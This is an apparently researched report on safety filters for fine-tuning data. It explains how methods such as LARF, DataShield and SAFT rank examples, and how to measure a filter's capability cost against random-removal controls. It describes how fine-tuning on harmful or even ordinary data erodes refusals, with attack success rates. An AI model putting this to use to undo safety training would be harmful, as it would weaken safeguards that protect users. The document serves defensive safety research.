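# Measuring what a safety data filter costs: capability tests for models fine-tuned on filtered data

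## What is a safety data filter, and what would it mean for one to cost capability?

A safety data filter is a rule or a model that scores a language model's training examples for safety risk and removes those above a threshold. Developers use such filters to keep a model from learning dangerous things or becoming less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Removing data may also make the model worse at ordinary tasks, such as arithmetic, programming or answering questions about biology. So developers test the model after training it on the filtered data, and they often report little or no loss of capability. The credibility of these reports depends on what the developers compared and how.

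### Training stages and scores

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a large language model processes a very large amount of text and adjusts its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 550 billion tokens. Further training turns this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful ones.

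Fine-tuning is additional training on a dataset far smaller than the pretraining corpus, usually to fit the model to a task or a style. The stage that teaches refusal is also fine-tuning, but here the word means the later adaptation of a model that already refuses. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned their models on 14,624 instruction-response pairs from each of two public collections, Alpaca and Dolly. Both are used often in this literature.

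A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. A model that falls from 50% to 48% has lost two percentage points, or 4% of its original score. Reports use both percentage points and relative percentages. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that filtering out weapons-related text cut a model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to random guessing. This means the model lost a third of its lead over guessing, not 33 points. On a test with four options per question, where guessing earns 25%, a fall from 40% to 35% would be a 33% cut by this measure.

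Safety tests turn the question around. Researchers put a list of harmful requests to the model, and a judge, usually another language model, labels each response safe or unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of those requests that the model answers instead of refusing, so lower is safer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives the usual formula:

attack success rate = responses judged unsafe ÷ harmful requests tested

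### Why anyone filters fine-tuning data

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning on as few as ten openly harmful examples was enough to undo most of a model's habit of refusing harmful requests. The share of test requests on which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a maximally harmful response rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

That result is a reason to keep harmful examples out of the training set. But the harmfulness rate also rose when the same researchers fine-tuned on data that wasn't meant to make the model unsafe. It went from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and helpful answers, and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly.

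These are old models, but newer ones show the same effect. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on each of the two collections, five times with different random seeds, and found a substantial rise in harmfulness in every case. In *DataShield* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 10,000 Alpaca examples. Its attack success rate on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests, rose from 11% to 61.75%. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on grade-school math word problems also weakened refusals substantially, though less than openly harmful data did.

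The size of the damage is hard to predict. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the slightly older Llama-3-8B on Alpaca in the same way, the figure rose only from 12.75% to 23.75%. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers and saw a lasting average increase in harmfulness in only the smallest. They also found that some models trained on multiple-choice data answered every prompt, including harmful requests, with a single letter, and that the automated judge marked many of those letters as unsafe. A loss of capability was therefore counted as a loss of safety, which is one reason to measure the two together.

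Fraser and colleagues kept the Alpaca and Dolly questions but replaced the human-written answers with the model's own. Fine-tuning on these answers led to much lower harmfulness, which suggests that the damage depends on what the examples contain and not just on retraining. Choosing the examples more carefully should then limit the damage, and it did in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. After they removed the fifth of the Alpaca examples that their method rated riskiest, Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate was 32.5% instead of 61.75%, though this was still about three times the rate before fine-tuning. They ran three safety benchmarks and no capability benchmark, so their experiment doesn't show what the model would have learned from the removed examples.

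### Three aims that a filter can have

The most familiar filters remove openly harmful examples, such as a dangerous request paired with a compliant answer. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models run this kind of moderation on uploaded data. Early moderation tools missed a lot. When Qi and colleagues tried three off-the-shelf tools on 100 harmful answers, the tools flagged between 17% and 27% of them, whereas a GPT-4 judge flagged all 100. Moderation is appealing for preserving capability, because few people want a model to learn from such examples anyway, but Alpaca contains very few of them to remove.

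A newer group of methods looks for safety-degrading examples, which look harmless but make a model fine-tuned on them more willing to answer harmful requests. These examples contain no toxic text, and Li, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* that ordinary toxicity classifiers were never designed to find them. The newer methods instead estimate how far each example would push the model towards compliance, typically from the model's internal activity. Zhang and colleagues' method ranked a long, affectionate answer to a parenting question among the riskiest examples and a one-line reply confirming that cats have no wings among the safest.

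Capability loss is a serious worry with this type of filter because it discards a lot of material that somebody put in the dataset for its usefulness. Li and colleagues removed 2,000 of 10,000 examples in their tests on programming, medical and mathematical data.

Other filters target knowledge, so that a model cannot help with a dangerous subject because it never learned it. Most of this filtering happens in pretraining because that is where models acquire most of their knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology. In this report, the target domain is the knowledge a filter should remove, here medicine, and an adjacent domain is the legitimate knowledge closest to it,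 here biology.

Rathi and Radford note that most leading laboratories use some basic data filtering for safety. A recent commercial example of the knowledge-removing approach at large scale is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the three-trillion-parameter class whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot announced in October 2026 that it had reduced the model's hacking ability. The company had removed cybersecurity data from the training corpus and from the environments it used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the announcement, the model scored 81% on an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version without these measures.

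Moonshot wanted the 9.5-point drop on that test. A drop on a test of everyday programming would be an unwanted loss, but Moonshot says that the model kept its general coding skill. For fine-tuning filters, there is no need to distinguish wanted from unwanted losses, because these filters are meant to protect refusals rather than remove a subject. A loss on any legitimate skill counts against them.

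### Capability cost is a difference between two models

The capability cost of a filter, on a given benchmark, is the score of a model trained without the filter minus the score of an otherwise identical model trained with it:

capability cost = score without filter − score with filter

A positive number means that the filter did harm. The number can be negative as well, since removing bad examples may help.

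A filter's effect on capability is the difference in score between a model fine-tuned on the filtered data and the same model fine-tuned on the full dataset. Suppose a company's model scores 60% on a mathematics test before fine-tuning and 64% after fine-tuning on filtered data. If the full dataset would have led to 67%, the filter lowered the score by three points. If it would have led to 64%, the filter made no difference, and if it would have led to 62%, the filter raised the score by two points. The company can't tell which of these is true from the rise from 60% to 64%, because that rise combines the effects of the training and the filter. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the rise alone that the filter did no damage.

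The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its abilities with viruses. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) observe that this improvement does not reveal how large the filter's effect had been, because nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. They trained filtered and unfiltered versions of their own protein models at each size, with the same number of training steps.

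O'Brien and colleagues built their experiment on the same principle. EleutherAI's companion article, *Deep Ignorance*, explains that the models share every setting except the data, which permits a causal claim about filtering. It also notes that developers who mention safety filtering of their commercial models had not published how much data they removed or precisely how the removal affected capabilities. Few outsiders could measure that effect, because doing so requires a second training run. A second fine-tuning run takes little compute, so there is much less excuse for leaving it out.

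### Where a loss can come from

It is hard to keep the comparison "otherwise identical" because removing examples changes more than one thing about a dataset. A loss of three points could therefore have any of several causes.

The most obvious way a filter can reduce capability is by removing examples that taught something useful. Filters that work on whole documents are prone to this, because unwanted passages often appear in documents that are otherwise fine. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. For the same loss of ability in medicine, which they intended to remove, their models lost less ability in biology than with document filtering. Fine-tuning filters usually keep or reject whole examples, so they discard useful explanations along with whatever made the examples risky.

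Filtering also shrinks the dataset. A model trained for three passes over 10,000 examples processes 30,000 examples, counting repeats. If a filter removes a fifth of the dataset, three passes give it only 24,000. The filtered model might do worse simply because it trained less, in which case removing 2,000 examples at random would have had the same effect. O'Brien and colleagues controlled for this by training their filtered models for slightly more than one pass over the remaining text, until they had processed the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered model. This equalises the amount of training but not the amount of different text.

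A filter can also change the mix of tasks and styles in the training data, because it does not remove examples evenly. In Dolly, Zhang and colleagues found that brainstorming and open-ended questions were heavily represented among the examples they rated riskiest, while classification and extracting facts from a given passage dominated the safest. If the riskiest examples are removed, short, closed answers make up a larger share of the model's training. The model may then write less detailed answers even if it has lost no knowledge. The models that replied to everything with a single letter are an extreme case of how training on a narrow range of formats can affect answers to unrelated questions. O'Brien and colleagues guarded against a shifted mix in one of their filtered models by replacing documents removed from the last phase of pretraining with others that contained suspicious keywords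 but that a classifier had approved. This kept the share of scientific text about the same.

The remedy depends on which of these is the cause. More training or more data can make up for a smaller dataset, and rebalancing can restore the mix. If the filter is discarding examples with irreplaceable content, the only options are to make the filter more precise or accept the loss.

### When a difference is only noise

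Even two well-matched models will seldom score exactly the same, with or without a filter. Question-sampling noise arises because a benchmark contains a finite set of questions, and the lower-scoring model might have come out ahead on another equally fair set. Answer-sampling noise arises because models usually generate words partly at random, so the same model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Training-run noise is the variation between models trained with the same recipe but a different random seed or order of data.

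The variation between random seeds is not negligible. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues saw, a small Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. They were testing safety, and capability scores may well vary less, but the capability losses being measured are often only a point or two.

Suppose a model trained on the full data scores 65% on a capability test and one trained on the filtered data scores 64%. The filter may have caused the one-point drop, or the random seed may have. Equal scores wouldn't show that the filter left capability intact either, because the test might be too small to detect a real loss or might not cover the skill that was lost.

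## How do fine-tuning filters choose examples, and what do they take out?

The way a filter scores training examples affects which ones it removes, and therefore whether a benchmark can detect the damage. Nearly all the methods rank the examples by a risk score and discard the highest-ranked ones before fine-tuning. They differ in where the score comes from.

### Content classifiers

Llama Guard, from Meta, is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. A developer can give it an instruction and its answer, get the probability that the pair is unsafe, and drop the examples with high probabilities. This method suits datasets with openly harmful answers but is less suited to safety-degrading examples, because their risk depends on how training on them would change a particular model, and Llama Guard has no information about that model.

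Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters by ranking ordinary data with Llama Guard. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on the 1,000 examples with the highest risk scores and another on the 1,000 with the lowest. If the ranking is good, the first copy should end up much less safe than the second. This happened for Llama-3-8B on Alpaca, where the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 was 43.75% for the high-risk copy and 18.75% for the low-risk copy. For Llama-3.1-8B on Dolly the order was reversed, with 40.75% for the high-risk copy and 55.25% for the low-risk copy. So classifiers don't seem to miss safety-degrading examples altogether, but a low risk score doesn't guarantee that an example is safe to train on.

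Asking a chat model directly works no better. In *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Choi, Du and Li (2024) asked Llama-2 whether fine-tuning on each example in a partly harmful dataset would be harmful. Its answers separated harmful from harmless examples worse than chance. Another model, Vicuna, rejected so much of the dataset that training on the rest would have been pointless.

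### LARF: closer to compliance or to refusal?

The newer methods use the model's hidden states to choose examples. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and a hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a token. Texts that the model processes in similar ways have similar hidden states. Li and colleagues use this similarity in Layer-Aware Representation Filtering (LARF), which works in three steps.

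The first is to find the layer most closely tied to refusal. They used another language model to generate 110 harmless instructions that sound dangerous, such as ones about how to "kill time", because a model on the edge of refusing reacts to small changes. Then they strengthened and weakened one layer at a time and counted refusals:

k(l) = the larger value of [c⁺(l, α) − c⁻(l, α)] ÷ α, for α = 0.1 and α = 0.2

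Here l is the layer, α is the size of the change, and c⁺ and c⁻ are the numbers of refusals after multiplying the layer's weights by 1 + α and 1 − α, respectively. The method uses the layer with the largest k, which was the 13th in both Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and the 18th in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

The second step builds two reference points. Li and colleagues took 100 harmful instructions and paired each with a harmful answer and with a refusal. They ran all the pairs through the model and recorded the chosen layer's hidden state at the end of each text. The average hidden state for the harmful answers is r_unsafe, and the average for the refusals is r_safe.

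In the third step, each training example d gets a score:

score(d) = sim(r(d), r_unsafe) − sim(r(d), r_safe)

The hidden state of the example, recorded in the same way, is r(d). The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A higher score means more risk. An example with a similarity of 0.60 to the harmful answers and 0.52 to the refusals scores 0.08.

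Both reference groups contain the same instructions, so subtracting one similarity from the other should largely cancel out the subject matter. The difference measures whether the model's answer reads like compliance or refusal, which is why a harmless answer to a parenting question can score high. The filter therefore responds to something very close to ordinary helpfulness, so its effect on capability needs checking.

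### DataShield: how far an answer moves the model

Zhang and colleagues started from a finding about what fine-tuning changes. After training on ordinary data, a model's hidden states still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones clearly. What had grown was the tendency to comply. Their filter, DataShield, therefore measures how far each example would push the model in that direction. The direction itself is a difference between two averages:

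v = average of h(x, y_accept) − average of h(x, y_refuse)

In this formula, x is a harmful prompt, y_accept is an answer that complies with it, and y_refuse is an answer that declines. The term h(x, y) is the hidden state at one layer, averaged over all the answer's tokens. Each average in the formula is over 100 prompts. The vector v points from refusing to complying, and the method rescales it to length 1.

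To choose the layer, Zhang and colleagues calculate B ÷ (B + W) for each one. B is the variation between the complying and the refusing answers along v, and W is the variation within each group. The layer with the highest ratio separates the two kinds of answer most cleanly. Each training example then gets a compliance shift score:

shift(x) = [h(x, y′) − h(x, y)] · v

Now x is the example's prompt, y′ is the answer in the dataset and y is the answer the model would have written. The dot stands for projection, which gives the length of the difference in the direction of v. An answer identical to the model's own would score zero. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning did much less damage when the model's own answers replaced the human-written ones.

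Generating an answer to every prompt is slow, so in practice DataShield replaces h(x, y) with the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. To check this shortcut, Zhang and colleagues compared average scores on seven datasets with compliance ratings from GPT-4, and the correlation was above 0.9 in all three models. But for Alpaca and Dolly they used stock phrases of agreement and refusal in place of the real answers, so the check shows that the score separates agreement from refusal, which is easier than ranking two helpful answers. The fine-tuning test is better evidence. Llama-3-8B had an attack success rate of 91% on DirectHarm4 after training on the 1,000 Dolly examples with the highest scores, and 2% after training on the 1,000 with the lowest.

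### An unrelated filter with the same name

In July 2026, a month after that paper, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) published a different method that is also called *DataShield*. Zhang's version computes its scores from a single model. Wu's combines three (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B), so that a developer can filter a dataset once and reuse it for other models. It also replaces each single reference average with a set of 16 directions:

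risk(z) = average over the models of [φ(z, U_unsafe) − φ(z, U_safe)]

Here z is a training example, U_unsafe is the set of directions most typical of harmful answers in a given model, and U_safe is the set most typical of refusals. The function φ gives the share of the squared length of the example's hidden state that lies within those directions, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Wu and colleagues also tested a finer filter, which split answers into short pieces and excluded the riskiest fifth from the training objective but kept them in the model's input. This may still exclude useful content. In an answer that listed the partners of an investment firm, the filter excluded several of the partners' surnames, which were the information requested.

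### Rankers, gradients and SAFT

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a ranker instead of using a hand-written formula for risk. It uses bilevel optimisation, which solves one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem trains a model on the fine-tuning data with a weight on each example. The outer problem sets the weights so that this model also predicts the answers in a trusted safe dataset well. The full algorithm trains two copies of the model, one on both datasets and one on the weighted fine-tuning data alone. If the first copy predicts a fine-tuning example worse than the second, the example conflicts with the safe data and its weight falls.

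Shen and colleagues dropped the second copy of the model in their experiments to save memory. As a result, the worse the remaining copy predicts an example, the more that example's weight falls, whatever the reason for the poor prediction. They justify this by assuming that a large enough model could fit every example almost perfectly. Where that assumption fails, difficult but harmless examples may be ranked lower along with the risky ones, and losing them could make the fine-tuned model less capable.

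Gradient methods estimate how training on an example would change the model's parameters. The gradient is the list of small parameter changes that would make a given answer more likely. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) presents Bi-Anchoring, which ranks examples by how much closer their gradients are to those of harmful reference examples than to those of safe ones. It uses only the first ten tokens of each answer, even if the answer is 300 tokens long.

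*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) was designed to detect harmful prompts, and other researchers later tested it as a training-data filter. It pairs each prompt with the word "Sure" and examines the gradient on the parameters most involved in safety. It doesn't use the answer in the dataset, so two examples with the same question get the same score even if their answers are very different, which is a serious handicap when filtering training data. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GradSafe rated riskiest, the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 was 7.5%, compared with 22.5% for 1,000 random examples.

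Choi and colleagues' method, SAFT, is for datasets that mix openly harmful examples with harmless ones. It needs 100 labelled examples for choosing its settings, but no reference answers. It subtracts the dataset's average hidden state from each example's hidden state, then finds the direction v₁ along which the examples vary most. Each example's score is s = (z · v₁)², where z is its hidden state after the subtraction. The method relies on the assumption that harmful examples lie far from the centre along v₁. Because the score is squared, an unusual but harmless example equally far from the centre on the opposite side scores just as high.

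All these methods need access to the internals of a model, but not necessarily the one being fine-tuned. Wu and colleagues scored their data entirely on open models, and Shen and colleagues found that a ranker trained with a small open model still worked for a larger one. A customer could therefore filter data before sending it to a company for fine-tuning. The methods differ considerably in how much computation they need. In Li and colleagues' tests, scoring Alpaca took half an hour on one processor with LARF, three hours on four processors with Bi-Anchoring, and six hours on eight processors with SEAL.

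### What the removed examples look like

Li and colleagues compared the 1,000 highest-risk examples in five datasets with each dataset as a whole. The ranges below cover the three models they used for scoring.

| Dataset | Average answer, all examples (tokens) | Average answer, 1,000 riskiest (tokens) | Point-by-point answers per 1,000, all examples | Point-by-point answers, 1,000 riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
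| Alpaca (general) | 138 | 333–354 | 276 | 516–872 |
| Dolly (general) | 75 | 225–320 | 80 | 177–222 |
| Magicoder (programming) | 361 | 452–479 | 259 | 288–629 |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 181 | 265–364 | 7 | 21–28 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 54 | 82–93 | 1.5 | 3–4 |

In every dataset, the riskiest answers are longer than average and more often lists. The 1,000 answers ranked safest in Alpaca averaged between 26 and 48 tokens, and only four or five were lists. Li and colleagues suggest that because refusals are short, training on long, itemised answers disrupts the model's tendency to refuse.

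Format can't be the whole explanation, though. He and colleagues also found many lists and mathematics questions among the examples their method rated riskiest. But when they fine-tuned on 100 randomly chosen examples of either type, the harm varied considerably between random seeds, and for mathematics it depended on which questions they had drawn. Some long answers must be much riskier than others, and a filter that relies heavily on length will discard the safer ones along with the riskier ones.

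The type of task also affects how a filter ranks an example. Brainstorming and open-ended questions are common at the high-risk end of Zhang and colleagues' ranking of the Dolly dataset. At least one example there was not entirely harmless, since it explained how to get out of school by faking a fever with a thermometer and a light bulb.

The examples that Wu and colleagues print suggest that filtering by their score would also leave a larger share of answers that hedge or correct the question. Their high-risk group includes a list of famous quotations, a list of signs that a partner is cheating, and an answer in which the assistant names the parts of its own body it would like to change. In the low-risk group, one answer explains that a computer model doesn't dream, and another declines to give a personal opinion on whether it is better to be a football player or a dragon. These few examples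 are hand-picked, but they are what one would expect from a score that favors answers resembling refusals.

The selection depends on which model does the scoring, so there is no fixed set of safety-degrading examples in Dolly that every good filter would find. Wu and colleagues compared the fifth of each dataset that each of four models scored as riskiest. On average, two models shared roughly two thirds of their choices on Alpaca and three fifths on Dolly. These shares correspond to Jaccard overlaps (the number of examples in both selections divided by the number in either) of 0.51 and 0.42. On Dolly, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 favoured general questions, open questions and brainstorming, much as Zhang and colleagues had found with models from the same two families. But Mistral selected more information extraction, which Zhang and colleagues had found among the safest material, and Google's Gemma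 2 selected more summaries.

### Where to draw the line

Filtering by score requires a threshold, and most of these papers set it by rank, removing the top 20% of examples. That figure comes from Shen and colleagues, whose main dataset combined 90,000 ordinary examples with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. Removing a fifth made sense there because about a fifth of the data was suspect. Li and colleagues explicitly followed that setting on ordinary data, where the right share to remove is unknown. Shen and colleagues removed only 10% when they filtered a harmless dataset.

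Because the threshold is a rank, the filter removes the same number of examples from a harmless dataset as from a dangerous one. The scores also don't seem to have a natural gap at which to cut, so an example just above the threshold is hardly different from one just below it. When Wu and colleagues scored Alpaca, the average was 0.032 and the standard deviation was 0.018. The riskiest fifth began at 0.047 and averaged 0.055. A bell curve with the same average and spread would give 0.047 and 0.057, so these figures show no sign of a separate cluster of dangerous examples.

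A stricter threshold, meaning a lower one, removes more harmless examples because risky examples are most concentrated at the highest scores, while most examples in the crowded middle of the distribution are harmless. Choi and colleagues' data was labeled, so they could count how many of each kind were removed. In one test, 900 of 3,000 examples were harmful. SAFT's most accurate setting removed about 530 harmful examples and 450 harmless ones. Another setting, which scored examples along four directions instead of one, removed 680 harmful examples and about 890 harmless ones, an increase of about 150 harmful and 440 harmless examples.

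Some of those removals may have been worthwhile anyway, because labels, like classifiers, can miss examples that degrade safety. Removing exactly the examples labeled harmful left the model giving harmful answers 32% of the time, compared with 29.6% after SAFT's less accurate selection.

Removing more data tends to look better when only safety is measured. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, after removing different shares of the data. Its attack success rate on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, was 28.7% after they removed a tenth, 12.3% after two fifths and 5.8% after four fifths. Removing examples at random also lowered the rate, from 60.8% at a tenth to 33.1% at four fifths, presumably because training on fewer examples did less to undo the model's refusals. They published no capability scores for these runs, so we can't tell at what point the extra safety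 stops being worth the lost data.

Removing the usual 20% of examples can still leave much of the risk. Llama-3-8B's attack success rate on DirectHarm4 was 79% after fine-tuning on 10,000 Dolly examples, and 60% when Zhang and colleagues removed the riskiest fifth before fine-tuning. A developer who wants a rate close to the 12.75% measured before fine-tuning would have to remove many more examples, and the capability loss at 20% would be a poor guide to the loss from removing that many.

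### Where a loss should appear

If the filter removes long, open-ended answers, any loss should be largest in tasks that call for them: brainstorming, giving advice, and explaining a subject without a source passage. Performance on classification and extraction should fall least, and might improve, since these tasks make up a larger share of the remaining data. Factual knowledge should hardly change because it comes mostly from pretraining.

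The filter's effect on mathematics and programming is harder to predict. In a dataset devoted to these subjects, it keeps most examples but tends to remove the longest solutions. Longer solutions tend to have more steps, so the filtered model may do as well as before on easy problems but worse on those that need a long chain of reasoning. An average score across easy and hard problems could hide this difference. Zhang and colleagues describe designing data that is both safe and useful for tasks with lengthy reasoning as a critical challenge.

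Filtering also removes a larger share of the training text than of the examples. If the riskiest tenth of a dataset has answers twice as long as the average, removing it takes away a fifth of the answer text. The length ratio in MetaMath was close to this for two of the three models.

These predictions apply to filters that choose examples as LARF and Zhang's DataShield do when they use Llama and Qwen models. For a filter that used Gemma 2's scores, summarisation would be a better capability to test first.

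## Which model should the filtered model be compared with?

The capability loss from filtering is the gap between a model fine-tuned on all the data and one fine-tuned on what the filter leaves. This gap doesn't show what caused the loss. Other comparison models can help find the cause, and one of them needs no training. The table lists the candidates for a dataset of 10,000 examples from which a filter removes 2,000. The scores are invented.

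| Model | Fine-tuning data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | none | 60 |
| All data | 10,000 examples | 66 |
| Random-removal control | 8,000 examples chosen at random | 64 |
| Filtered | the 8,000 examples with the lowest risk scores | 66 |
| Filtered, with replacements | the same 8,000 plus 2,000 new examples | 68 |

The model before fine-tuning is a poor baseline for measuring the filter's effect, because any difference from it combines the effects of the filter and the training. *MM-DataLoop* (2026) describes a model for images and text trained on filtered data. This model scored an average of 3.68 points higher than the base model on tests with answer options and 2.14 points lower on tests with free-form or numerical answers. The lower score may come from the training data as a whole, so it isn't evidence against the filter.

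The untrained model is still worth testing, because it shows whether the benchmark can detect a loss. In the table, fine-tuning on all the data raised the score by six points, and a bad filter could have lost that gain. If fine-tuning had raised the score by only half a point, almost any filter would have looked harmless.

### Splitting the cost into size and content

The random-removal control has lost as many examples as the filtered model, but not the same ones. It therefore splits the cost into two parts:

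size effect = score with all data − score after random removal

content effect = score after random removal − score with filter

capability cost = size effect + content effect

The size effect is the loss from having fewer examples. The content effect is the additional loss from removing these particular examples instead of average ones. In the table, the size effect is 66 − 64 = 2 points, the content effect is 64 − 66 = −2 points, and the capability cost is zero. A developer who trained only the all-data and filtered models would correctly report no loss, but wouldn't know that the removed examples were less useful than average, or that the smaller dataset had lowered the score by two points. Adding new examples could recover those points, as in the last row.

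The effects can also cancel the other way round. If the model overtrains on the full dataset, removing examples at random might raise its score from 66 to 68, while a filter that discards useful material leaves it at 66. The capability loss is again zero, but a better filter would have produced a better model.

*Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) reports a text classification experiment in which the size and content effects almost cancel. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.6444 with all the data, 0.5851 after 256 examples were removed at random, and 0.6441 when a method for finding mislabelled examples chose the 256. The size effect is therefore 0.0593 and the content effect is −0.0590, for a total drop in score of 0.0003. Both effects depend on the random-removal score, but it cancels when they are added. If that run scored low by chance, both effects look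 larger than they are, and the sum doesn't reveal the error.

One random removal is therefore not enough for the comparison. *MM-DataLoop* reports three, each deleting 9,967 examples, the same number as the filter. The three models scored 62.93, 62.87 and 62.42, and the filtered model scored 62.95. The filter looks better than random removal by 0.02 to 0.53 points, depending on the random draw.

The all-data model's score can also be low by chance. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) trained all three models, with three random seeds each, on Tulu 3, an open fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. Their filter removed the fifth of the examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. On IFEval, a test of following instructions exactly, a small Qwen model scored 37.2% with all the data, 45.2% after random removal (the control) and 46.1% with the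 filter. The filtered model therefore scored 8.9 points above the all-data model but only 0.9 above the control. The all-data average has a standard error of 7.4 points, against 0.7 for the control, so one of its three runs probably went badly. Without the control, the 8.9-point difference might have been attributed to the filter.

The control also has to remove the same number of examples as the filter. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) filtered 1,000 conversations to prevent misalignment, meaning behaviour such as deception or flattery. Their filter removed 244 conversations, but their first control removed 500. They acknowledged that this couldn't separate the effect of which conversations they removed from the effect of how many, so they added a control that removed 244 at random. For one small Qwen model, the filter clearly beat this control. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1,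 the control did better, with a misalignment score of 0.0073, against 0.0117 for the filter and 0.0128 for the unfiltered data. These differences are tiny, and the test didn't measure capability. But if they had compared the filter only with the unfiltered data, its choice of conversations would have seemed to reduce GPT-4.1's misalignment.

### Equal passes or equal steps?

A smaller dataset raises the question of how long to train on it. A training step is one update of the model, based on one batch of examples:

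steps = passes over the data × examples ÷ batch size

Li and colleagues used three passes (also called epochs) and batches of 32. With these settings, training takes about 938 steps on 10,000 examples and 750 on 8,000. If a developer keeps the three passes, the filtered model gets a fifth less training, and the comparison measures the effect of adding a filter to an existing recipe and changing nothing else. If they keep the 938 steps instead, the filtered model goes through its examples 3.75 times, and the comparison measures the effect of removing examples while the amount of training stays the same.

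The choice between equal passes and equal steps hardly matters if the score levels off well before the end of training. If the model is still improving at step 750, equal passes make the filter look worse than equal steps do. If the model has started to memorise its examples, the extra repetition under equal steps can make the filter look worse. Training the random-removal control both ways shows how much of the size effect comes from too few training steps.

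Even when both models train for the same number of steps, the result may hold only for that length of training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares models pretrained on about 670 million tokens of web text with models pretrained on filtered versions of the same text, though the filters were for quality, not safety. For the larger models, the ranking of the filtered and unfiltered versions reversed as computation increased, and the reversal came earlier as model size increased.

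### Other settings that must match

The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, usually falls over the course of a run, so a shorter run needs its own complete schedule. If a developer stops a 938-step run at step 750, the model misses the final small adjustments, and any resulting loss of capability may be wrongly attributed to the filter. The starting rate also matters, and Reddy and colleagues tried three before settling on one. It is fair to use one rate for every model, or to search equally hard for the best rate for each, but not to tune only the filtered model.

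The filtered model and its control can train on the same number of examples but different amounts of text, because LARF tends to remove long answers. If the fifth it removes contains 30% of the answer text, the filtered model trains on an eighth less answer text than its control, so some of the apparent effect of content is due to size. A second control that deletes random examples of the same lengths as those the filter removed could separate the two effects. In six of the 11 largest parts of Tulu 3, by contrast, Reddy and colleagues' filter removed examples that were clearly shorter than the ones it kept.

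The developer should test all the models with the same prompt template, the standard wording and formatting around each question. A model may do worse with a template unlike the one in its training data, whatever the filter removed. The decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token and how much it may write, should match too. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so that the models always output the most probable token. The limit on answer length needs particular care if the filter removes long answers, because the all-data model may then write longer solutions than the filtered model. A tight limit would cut off more of the all-data model's solutions, lowering its score and hiding a loss in the filtered model's capability.

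### Four published designs

Li and colleagues compared their filtered model with random removal, averaged over three runs. Both models trained on 8,000 examples for three passes, so the number of steps also matched. Apart from noise, any difference must come from which examples were missing, including how long they were, so this is a good way to measure the content effect. But they published no capability scores for a model fine-tuned on all 10,000 examples, so the size effect and the total effect on capability are unknown. The filtered models scored close to the control, and Li and colleagues concluded that their filter does not reduce usefulness. The comparison shows only that the filter lowers scores about as much as deleting 2,000 examples at random. Both could lower scores by three points, for example, and the comparison would not reveal it.

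They also gave no capability scores from before fine-tuning, and they trained the models lightly in this experiment. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, and applied it to only two of the seven large weight matrices in each layer. Their experiments on selecting risky data had applied it to all seven. If the lighter training changed the models very little, almost any two versions of the dataset would have produced similar scores.

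Zhang and colleagues' DataShield paper (June 2026) compared the filtered model with the original model and with one fine-tuned on the unfiltered data. Capability tests on these models would have measured the total capability loss from filtering, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to use the filter. They wouldn't have shown why a loss occurred, because no control model was trained on data with examples removed at random, and the filtered model took a fifth fewer training steps, since it made three passes over a smaller dataset.

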